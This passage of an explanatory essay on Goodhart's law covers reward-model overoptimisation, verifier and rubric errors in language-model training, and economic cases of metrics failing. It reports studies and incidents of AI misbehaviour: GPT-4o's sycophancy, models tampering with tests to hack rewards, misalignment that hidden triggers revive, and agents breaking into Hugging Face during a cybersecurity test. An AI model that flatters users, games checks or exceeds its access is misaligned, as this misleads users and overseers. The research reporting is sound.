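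The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and a larger β means an earlier peak. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak for best-of-n sampling at d = α/(2β), with a score of α²/(4β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a score of β × d, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot hold very near d = 0, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero.

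The researchers attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing answers outside the range the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

In these experiments, a KL penalty acted much like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given distance from the original model, the gold score was no higher than without the penalty. The proxy score was higher at the same distance, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Their gold model also leaves out the mistakes that human raters make, so the experiments cover only part of the difference between a reward model and what people want.

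The same problem occurs in *direct alignment*, where developers train the language model on people's comparisons without first building a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. When the limit on this movement was loose, most runs of the largest model did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

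The 2022 experiments showed that more comparisons made a proxy more robust, but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy can improve on the original by more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

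where K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The term with K arises because moving a limited distance from the original policy can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by only a limited amount. The other term arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the data give no reason to prefer any answer outside them. The best of 2M normally distributed rewards is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%. Beyond a divergence of roughly ln(pM), the data cannot support any further gain, and the policy risks fitting the proxy's errors.

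Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score each could reach. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 99.0% for ln M. The ln M curve therefore fitted nearly as well as √(ln M), though √(ln M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset had only two prompts. The improvement may therefore be due as much to the variety of prompts as to the number of comparisons. They did not use human preferences or train a policy, and say that both tests remain to be done.

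### What the reward leaves out

Nobody plans the errors in a reward model, but a designer who writes a reward by hand often knows that it leaves something out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse such omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, but they compete for limited attention, so the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy reward includes only revenue and engagement quality.

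Suppose revenue and engagement, the two that the system measures, start at 1 each, the other two start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. The total is then 16. As the system raises the measured two at the expense of the others, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. If it continues until the proxy is as high as possible, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1, the other two drop to zero, and the total falls to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, so it can't be used to tell when the four are in balance.

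Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, every omitted quantity ends at its lowest possible value. They also give conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. An omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough, and extreme gains in some quantities must not be able to make up for extreme losses in others. Formally, the second condition is that the set of achievable states above any given total value is closed and bounded. If each unit of lost well-being always produced one unit of revenue and the two counted equally, for example, the total value would never change, however much well-being was lost.

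The theorem depends on all the features competing for the same resources and on the system maximizing the proxy. Omitted features can instead improve along with the measured ones, and leaving them out may then do no harm.

Rewarding too many things can be as damaging as leaving something out of the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give credit for reaching a useful intermediate stage as well as the goal. Suppose a goal is worth 100 points and each round trip to it takes 50 steps, so a policy that keeps returning averages 2 points a step. If the designer also gives 5 points for each step spent at a stopping place on the way, the policy that scores highest on this proxy reward stays there and never reaches the goal.

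### Sudden changes in larger policies

If more optimisation can make a harmless proxy harmful, a more capable system might go wrong where a weaker one did not. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine flawed proxies in four simulators, three of which Laidlaw and colleagues later reused. They varied the size of the policy network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the network grew, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly.

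The policy that blocks the on-ramp is one of the sudden cases. Smaller networks trained on average speed learned to merge onto the highway, which briefly slowed the other cars. Larger networks stopped the self-driving cars before they could merge. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but acting so early would have done political damage that the proxy did not measure.

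Some kinds of flaw did more harm than others, though nine proxies are too few to establish a general rule. Four proxies measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these led to a fall in the true reward. Another four substituted one quantity for another, such as using speed in place of commuting time, and three of these led to a fall. In an Atari game where the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, larger networks shot less but survived longer, and so scored more points in the game itself.

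A developer who extrapolates from small policies could miss a sudden change. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest comparing each new policy's behaviour with a trusted policy's, to detect such a change before anyone sees the outcome.

The language-model experiments do not show the same effect of greater capability. In the 2022 OpenAI study, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found that their smallest model overoptimised almost at once and that their largest was less prone to it. Whether greater capability makes a proxy less safe may depend on how hard the proxy's flaws are to exploit. Pan and colleagues' proxies may have had loopholes that only a skilful policy could exploit, while even a weak language model can easily learn to write longer answers.

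### What each remedy must know in advance

A distance penalty needs a suitable strength and a base policy that already behaves acceptably. In Laidlaw and colleagues' theory, the right strength is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under that policy. Developers can estimate r by running the base policy and measuring the true outcome for a sample of what it does. With 100 independent measurements and roughly normal data, an estimate of 0.9 is compatible with values from about 0.85 to 0.93. For a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the largest χ² divergence from the base policy at which the theory still guarantees an improvement in true reward could then be anywhere from 3.7 to 7.6.

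Max-min training requires a value for the same correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several and chose 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose because those values produced the policies with the best worst-case reward. They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose the value. Too low a value keeps the policy close to the base policy, and too high a value removes the protection.

Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires an estimate of the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, which depends on policies that nobody has run. If the real angle is larger than the designers assumed, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Developers who can measure the true outcome during training can more simply stop when it begins to fall.

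It is unclear whether a penalty is better than stopping training early. Laidlaw and colleagues' main results compare penalties with the base policy and with full training on the proxy, but not with proxy training stopped at its best point. The OpenAI researchers made a similar comparison and found no advantage for a KL penalty on actions. They did not test penalties on occupancy, which did better in the tasks with many steps. A KL penalty also offers little protection if the reward's errors have heavy tails.

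Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy regularly as the situation changes. This requires less knowledge in advance, but someone has to keep measuring what the proxy leaves out. In RLHF, the equivalent is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. The 2022 formula implies that splitting a total distance d into k rounds adds β × d × ln k to the gold score, if α and β stay the same in every round and the rounds' distances sum to d. Four rounds would add about 1.4 × β × d. The OpenAI researchers had not tested this, and expected the formula to fail once the rounds became very short.

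## Tests, rubrics and user ratings as rewards for language models

The overoptimisation experiments used simulators, or a large reward model in place of human judgement. Companies that train language models for the public combine several rewards, such as users' ratings, the results of programs that check answers, and scores from another model that marks answers against a list of criteria. All of these rewards depend on premise 5.

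### Thumbs up and thumbs down

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and it began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The updated model was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.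 Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

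The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that training had just used as a reward. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, flattery raises both the reward and the trial result, so the agreement between them is no evidence that users are better off. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A click may accurately reflect how someone feels about an answer at the time but poorly predict what they will think of it a month later.

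OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored an earlier version of the model. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and base more of its feedback on long-term satisfaction. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy compared with the other changes.

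### Programs that check answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can base the reward on a *verifier*, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Flattery doesn't affect the verifier's result, but the verifier can still accept wrong answers, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

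Let p be the share of a model's answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the share of right answers is

correctness = p(1 − q).

Suppose training raises the share of answers that pass (p) from 0.5 to 0.8, while the share of passing answers that are wrong (q) rises from 0.1 to 0.3. Correctness, p(1 − q), rises from 0.45 to 0.56, even though wrong answers that pass grow from 5% to 24% of all answers. If q ends above about 0.44, correctness falls instead; at 0.5, it drops to 0.40. A developer who sees only the reward can't tell these cases apart, because p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in all of them.

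Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the rise to 0.56 would not count as reward hacking, because the model ends up better than it started. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call every accepted wrong answer a hack, including honest mistakes that slip through. They treat training as a continuous process and show that correctness falls whenever

p × (speed at which q rises) > (1 − q) × (speed at which p rises).

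The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers. When p is 0.5 and q is 0.1, correctness falls only if q rises by more than 1.8 points for every point of p. When p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, a rise of about 0.9 points is enough. Once a model already scores well with the verifier, a smaller rise in q for each point of p can therefore lower correctness.

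Moya and colleagues also work out when q rises. For right answers (G), hacks (H) and rejected answers (N), let s be the average direction in which training would have to move the model's parameters to make that kind of answer more probable. Then q rises when

(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q × |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The second term is never negative. It grows with q because training reinforces hacks in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. The first term is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over right answers. It can also be negative, in which case it may limit hacks. In a small simulated task, correctness and acceptance both improved when q started at 0.1. When q started at 0.3, correctness improved and then declined, and when q started at 0.5, correctness declined throughout.

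To find the hacks, developers generally have to check accepted answers in some way other than with the verifier. Studying the training record more closely isn't enough, because the rewards and the record would be the same for a task in which the verifier accepted exactly the same answers and all of them were right.

Moya and colleagues tested such audits on a small language model that had to rewrite strings of digits, with a verifier that checked only the end of each result. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also pushed the model away from hacks that the audits had found, correctness rose to 97.2% with every accepted answer audited and 95.2% with a quarter of them audited. The researchers had shown the model as many hacks as right answers beforehand, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a model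 would discover such a flaw by itself.

### A few bad examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies how reward hacking arises in models. The task is a number puzzle inside a small programming project. A model can pass the project's test by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the project's files. The researchers check the solution separately and never use that check as a reward.

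Only two of the eight open models trained directly on the task learned to hack the reward. The other six got better at the puzzle, although their reward had the same loophole.

The result changed when the researchers first trained models to imitate about 15,600 worked solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions were hacks, which the usual quality filter had kept because they passed the test. Several models that had not hacked before began to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, ended with a hacking rate of 96%. Its trick targeted the test, whereas a model that had discovered hacking without the examples made the puzzle easier.

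Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, and two smaller models had hacking rates below 20%. The rate for one of these, Llama-3.2-3B, reached about 80% when the researchers raised the share of hacks to 5% or more in a set of 2,000 examples that the model had earlier learned to imitate. The effect of the same flawed verifier therefore depended on the model and its earlier training, so developers also need to examine that training data to judge whether a reward is safe to optimise.

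Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on the same puzzle in *Right in the Right Way*. They trained a second model to distinguish human solutions from the policy's, then rewarded the policy with the test result multiplied by the second model's estimate of the probability that a human wrote the solution. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with little hacking, whereas a policy trained on the test result alone ended up hacking the test. The second model is also a proxy, but it keeps learning as the policy changes, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. However, the method needs examples of people doing the task properly.

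### Which verifier errors do harm

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways a verifier can be wrong. A model had to name the features of a request that led an access-control policy to allow or block it. Requests had ten features with 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for the researchers to calculate exactly which features mattered. The true score rewards naming those features and penalises naming others, and a perfect answer scores 1. The model scored 0.731 before the researchers trained it for 150 steps on different rewards.

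| Reward used in training | How often it prefers the worse of two explanations | Final true score, by run |
|---|---|---|
| The exact score | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| How many relevant features the model names, with no penalty for others | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Whether the stated decision is right, whatever the reasons | 50.4% | 0.714 |
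| The exact score, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The exact score, but with some similar features confused | 3.0% | 0.844, 0.806 |

When the reward depended only on whether the named features were enough, the model padded its explanations with features unrelated to the decision. In the first run, the proxy ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Rewarding only the decision also failed, because this kind of training learns from differences between several answers to the same question. Nearly all the answers stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps had no difference to learn from.

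Some large scoring errors did no damage. One verifier used an out-of-date policy with a rule missing and scored the final explanations more than 0.3 too low, but the models trained on it still reached 0.875 and 0.840. Its scores mostly preserved the ranking of the explanations, which is most of what the training uses. Using a language model as the judge also did no measurable harm in a single run. For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that scored them too low (plausible range 1.7 to 7.3).

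The researchers repeated the padding experiment ten times with different software, models and settings. Training on the proxy did worse than training on the exact score every time, but the gap was smaller, at 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. They tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. They also tried the original models on real access policies, where the padding model got the highest overall score because long lists of features happen to score well there. Comparing the models only on those policies would therefore have favored the one that had learned to hack.

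### Checks that leave things out

A verifier can be accurate on everything it checks and still leave most of what the user wanted unchecked. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models to meet formal requirements attached to a request, such as including exactly five numbers in the answer. Averaged over five model set-ups, the score for meeting the requirements rose from 27 to 45 out of 100, but another language model's rating of how well the answers dealt with the request itself fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

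Yoon and colleagues improved both scores, to 35 and 4.6, by adding a bonus for answers that would also be reasonably probable if the request did not include the requirements. They had to set an upper limit on that probability, because without a limit the bonus led to repetitive text.

Developers use *rubrics* to cover more of what makes an answer good. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one question. For a question about a painkiller, the criteria might include stating the maximum dose and warning about alcohol. A language model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the met criteria's share of the total weight.

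Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) to mark its answers against rubrics. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers with the same rubrics, but its marks were not used in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training verifier had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

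| Training verifier and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The 83% agreement was measured on answers that had not yet been optimised for the verifier. By the end of training, the whole panel rejected about two thirds of the new medical credits that the weak verifier gave. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

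The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, read claims into the answer that it never made, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

The panel is a better judge than either verifier, but it is not ground truth. Its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, which leaves many disputed cases. The count is also conservative, because all three members must reject a credit for it to be included. And since the panel uses the same rubrics, it can't measure anything they omit. Mahmoud and colleagues found that strong judges preferred the model trained with the strong verifier when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model when they didn't. The trained model's answers had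 become more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the trained model itself. They had it write answers with access to the rubric, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. During each run, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores, and it peaked within 100 steps of when they did. This doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' theorem, which only rules out a guarantee against every possible pattern of errors. The measure probably works because the model has already learned roughly what the criteria mean, so it might fail on a subject the model has learned poorly.

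### When reward hacking spreads

Khalifa and colleagues found that models which had learned to hack the number puzzle also hacked ordinary programming tasks. But models that hack in one way do not necessarily hack in another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models text games with planted opportunities to cheat. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited a bug in the game in 28% of its runs. Across the 12 models, the correlation between the rates of these two hacks was about 0.01, although each rate is based on few runs. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced them but did not stop them in the five models the researchers tested this way.

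In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that they seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

Learning to hack rewards may also lead a model to misbehave in ways that earn no reward. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that models which learned to hack rewards in a production training setting went on to other serious misbehaviour. This wider misbehaviour disappeared when the training prompts presented reward hacking as acceptable, even when the models still learned to hack.

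This remedy is called *inoculation prompting*. The usual explanation is that a well-behaved assistant might use a hack that the prompt allows, so learning the hack need not change the model's behaviour elsewhere. Two teams independently tested the idea in 2025 papers with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. One paper found that models trained this way still hacked low-stakes tasks but were much less likely to hack unfamiliar programming tasks. The other reports that the method can reduce sycophancy as well as reward hacking.

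A model may pass standard tests and still misbehave on other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and then tried several remedies. Models treated with one of these, inoculation prompting, behaved well on the standard questions, but prompts worded like the inoculation prompt brought the misbehaviour back, even when the new prompts meant the opposite.

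Diluting the bad examples had a similar effect. When 20% of GPT-4o's fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a format that resembled the training code.

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on prepared examples instead of with rewards, so their results may not fully apply to Anthropic's setting. They also tried inoculation on answers the model had written itself and on answers that included written reasoning, both probably closer to Anthropic's training. The hidden misbehaviour generally became less common, but it did not disappear.

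## When people respond to the metric

Training moves a language model towards whatever its reward scores too highly. People shift in the same way once they know what a metric counts and have something to gain from it. Premise 6 is that these reactions don't change the relation between metric and outcome. Economists were dealing with failures of this premise decades ago, and one of those failures prompted Goodhart's remark in 1975.

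### British money, 1971 to 1987

In the early 1970s many central banks hoped to control inflation by steering the money supply. This works only if the money supply has a stable relation to incomes and prices, so economists at the Bank of England estimated equations that predicted the amount of money from income, prices and interest rates. Economists can measure money narrowly as M1, which covers cash and deposits that people can spend at once, or more broadly as M3, which also covers deposits that earn interest. In March 1972 one of the Bank's economists judged the equations accurate enough to guide policy.

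In September 1971, however, the Bank had introduced a reform called Competition and Credit Control, which ended the ceilings on bank lending and the agreements by which the big banks fixed their interest rates. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, compared the old equations' predictions with data from the next ten quarters. M3 grew faster than predicted in nine of them, and in eight the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. The M1 equation missed by that much in only two quarters. By December 1973, when the Bank in effect abandoned the policy, broad money had grown by 72%, according to Needham (2014).

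Hacche attributed the failure mainly to the banks, which had begun to compete for large deposits and to issue certificates of deposit. This gave companies a better reason to hold M3. His equations explained M3 better once he added the interest rate on those certificates. The Bank had some warning. In *Competition and Credit Control*, Goodhart (2014) recalls three internal papers from 1969, one of them his own. Their common theme was that if the ceilings and the cartel were abolished together, the Bank would still need some power to stop banks bidding for funds.

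Goodhart made his remark at a conference in Sydney. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account later posted on a blog, calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. He had noticed that such relations had broken down in several countries, seemingly worst for the measure of money that each country had chosen as its target. Chance may explain part of this, because countries tended to choose the measure with the steadiest record, and the best of several records probably owes something to luck, like the score of the luckiest driving program.

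The Thatcher government's monetary targets, which people often use to illustrate the law, came after it. Britain published its first target in July 1976, although *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73* shows that officials had followed unpublished objectives since 1971. In March 1980 the government set targets several years ahead for £M3, the sterling version of M3. Three months later it cut interest rates even though £M3 was still growing too fast. It stopped publishing targets for £M3 in 1987.

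These later overshoots are poor evidence for Goodhart's law. The link between £M3 and inflation had already broken down by the end of the 1970s, as *The 1981 Budget* points out, so the new targets could have done little to weaken it. In *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, Hotson (2010), who worked at the Bank for most of that period, adds that officials wanted the targets to constrain government spending and borrowing, and never based them on an equation. He also recalls that the Bank's most robust equation for money demand related banknotes to consumer spending, and that the Bank used it to forecast how many notes to print.

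The better evidence is from 1971 to 1974, when new rules gave banks new opportunities. That was enough to make the relation fail, even if nobody was trying to defeat a target.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a general argument for why this happens. A statistical relation between, say, inflation and unemployment reflects the decisions of many firms and workers, who follow rules suited to the policy they expect. If the policy changes, they have reason to change their rules, so a relation estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

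Suppose that firms hire more people when prices rise faster than expected, so that

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

In an economy where inflation has varied around 2% for years and everyone expects 2%, unemployment averages 5% and falls by half a point for each extra point of inflation. A government that relies on this pattern and holds inflation at 6% would expect 3% unemployment. Unemployment does fall to 3%, but it returns to 5% once people expect 6% inflation. More data from the earlier years would only have given a more precise estimate of the same misleading slope.

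According to the first-person account of Goodhart's law, the law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is somewhat broader, because the authorities respond to a target as well. For example, they may overlook manipulation so they can claim success.

The critique gives no way to predict how much a relation will change. The M1 equation held up fairly well after the 1971 reform, which mostly affected deposits that earn interest. To predict the size of a change, economists try to estimate things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences and what their options cost them, and work out the new behaviour from those estimates.

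### Buying a feature

Computer scientists study a version of this problem under the name *strategic classification*, from a 2016 paper of that title by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. It is a game with two moves. A decision-maker first publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features x. Each person then changes x to whatever x′ gives the largest value of

benefit of the decision f(x′) − cost of moving from x to x′.

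The decision-maker wants the rule to be right about the people as they were before they changed anything.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would repay a loan. A certain pattern of phone use appears in 400 of those 500, and in 100 of the 500 who would not repay. The lender announces that it will lend to anyone with the pattern. A loan is worth $100 to an applicant. Among applicants without the pattern, half of those who would repay and half of those who would not can fake it for $30, while faking it would cost the rest $150. So half of the applicants without the pattern fake it.

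| | Have the pattern | Share of these who repay | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 500 | 80% | 80% |
| After half of the others buy it | 750 | 60% | 65% |
| If all the others could buy it | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |

The correlation between the pattern and repayment drops from 0.6 to 0.35 when half of the applicants can buy the pattern, even though no applicant's likelihood of repaying has changed.

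A lender that expects this can sometimes set a stricter rule. Suppose it wants to lend to people with true scores of at least 60, each extra point costs an applicant $5, and a loan is still worth $100. Applicants will then pay for up to 20 extra points. If the published threshold is 60, anyone with a true score of at least 40 can get a loan. If it is 80, the lender gets exactly the people it wanted, but those with true scores below 80 have to pay to raise them, even though they were already qualified. If only half the applicants can raise their scores, no threshold selects exactly the right people. At 80, the lender rejects qualified applicants who can't raise their scores, and at 60 it accepts unqualified ones who can.

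People's responses can also improve a metric. In the lending example, suppose that faking the pattern is cheap only for people with a steady income, and that these are the people who repay. The 100 good applicants who lacked the pattern now buy it and nobody else does, so buying it signals that an applicant will repay. As a result, 83% of those with the pattern repay, none of those without it do, and 90% of the decisions are correct.

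A response can improve the outcome when the feature helps to cause it (premise 4). Suppose the feature is a course in managing money instead of the phone pattern, and the course turns bad borrowers into good ones. If half of those who had not taken the course now take it, 200 of them start to repay, and the number of good borrowers rises from 500 to 700. An exam that leads pupils to learn the subject works the same way. Whether a response counts as gaming therefore depends on what else changes when people change the feature, which the lender can't tell from the feature alone.

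### Forecasts that change the traffic

Companies usually deal with such reactions by retraining the model on new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) examines under what conditions repeated retraining settles down. A prediction is *performative* if using it changes what it predicts. D(θ) is the distribution of data that arises when a model with parameters θ is in use. Each round of retraining chooses a new θ to fit the data that the previous one produced. A model is *stable* if its θ is already the best fit to D(θ), so that retraining would leave it unchanged.

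Suppose an app forecasts how many minutes a road will take, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is long. If a forecast of θ minutes leads to an actual time of 60 − 0.5θ, a forecast of 50 produces a time of 35. Each time the company retrains the app, the last actual time becomes the next forecast. The forecasts after 50 are 35, 42.5, 38.75 and about 40.6, and they approach 40, which is correct once drivers have reacted to it. If drivers react more strongly, so that the time is 88 − 1.2θ, a forecast of 40 would again be correct, but retraining from 50 gives forecasts of 28, 54.4, 22.7 and 60.7, each further off than the last.

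The general theorem has three conditions. The loss must curve upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ, its gradient must change no faster than a rate β as the data or the parameters change, and a change of one unit in the parameters must shift the data by no more than ε. If

ε < γ/β,

repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. With squared error γ and β are equal, so the limit on ε is 1, and the two roads have an ε of 0.5 and 1.2. Large neural networks generally break the first condition, so the theorem gives no assurance about them. A stable model is also not necessarily the best one available, because another model might bring about data that are easier to predict or a world that people prefer.

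### Paying people to fool an algorithm

Retraining reacts after people have changed their behaviour. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, estimate in advance how much people will change, much as the Lucas critique recommends. In the simplest case, a rule pays a person β for each unit of some behaviour, and moving d units away from normal costs that person ½ × c × d². The best choice is then

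d = β/c.

The researchers therefore fit the rule to the behaviour it will produce, x + β/c, rather than to the ordinary behaviour x. Features that are easy to fake get less weight. The rule can misrank people because c differs between them; if c were the same for everyone, their behaviour would all shift by the same amount and the ranking would stay correct.

They first compared this with retraining in a simulation they designed to show how standard methods can fail. The results are squared errors, so lower is better.

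| Rule | Error if nobody reacts | Error after people react |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Retrained once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Retrained twice | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| Retrained 100 times | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Rule that anticipates reactions | 9.2 | 1.9 |

Anyone who tested these rules on old data would have picked the first rule, which was by far the worst in use. The retrained rules in the table used data from all earlier rounds. When the researchers retrained on only the latest round, the weight on the feature that was easiest to fake kept alternating between high and low.

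To measure how hard phone behaviour is to fake in practice, the researchers recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks the app offered a randomly chosen payment for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. Texting was very easy to increase this way. Each extra US cent per text led to about 25 more texts a week, whereas each extra cent per person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to fake than incoming ones. The most adept tenth of people found faking at least 2.5 times as easy as the least adept tenth.

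In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they had a high income, a high intelligence test score or high overall phone activity. Participants faced either a standard rule or one that accounted for faking, and only some saw the formula. The table gives the typical error in dollars. The average payment was about $3.

| | Income: standard | Income: robust | All targets: standard | All targets: robust |
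|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula hidden | 3.24 | 3.23 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Formula shown | 3.87 | 3.66 | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Across all targets, publishing the standard formula raised the error by 23%. Switching to the robust formula and publishing that raised it by only 8%. This result is useful to regulators who want companies to explain their scoring rules, because companies often object that openness leads to gaming.

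The experiment has weaknesses. Each of the pooled figures rests on only 216 to 252 weeks of individual participation. Phone use explained just 2% of the variation in income to begin with, so the robust rule protected a very weak predictor. Measuring costs by experiment is also expensive, so Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper substitute and asked 177 people, from economists to online workers, to guess how participants would respond. The costs implied by their guesses were too low but correlated at 0.75 with the measured ones.

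### A recommender that changes its users

The lender's applicants knew about the rule and reacted on purpose. Users of a recommendation system may change simply because they use it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user who prefers content near 0.2 on a scale but gets used to whatever the system shows. After t recommendations, the user's current preference is

(α × 0.2 + sum of past recommendations) / (α + t).

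At each of 100 steps, the user says whether the content should be higher or lower, and the system adjusts it by an amount that depends on a setting ω. The system scores well when its content is close to the user's current preference. Another setting, α, determines how many recommendations count for as much as the user's original preference, with five needed when α is 5 and fifty when α is 50.
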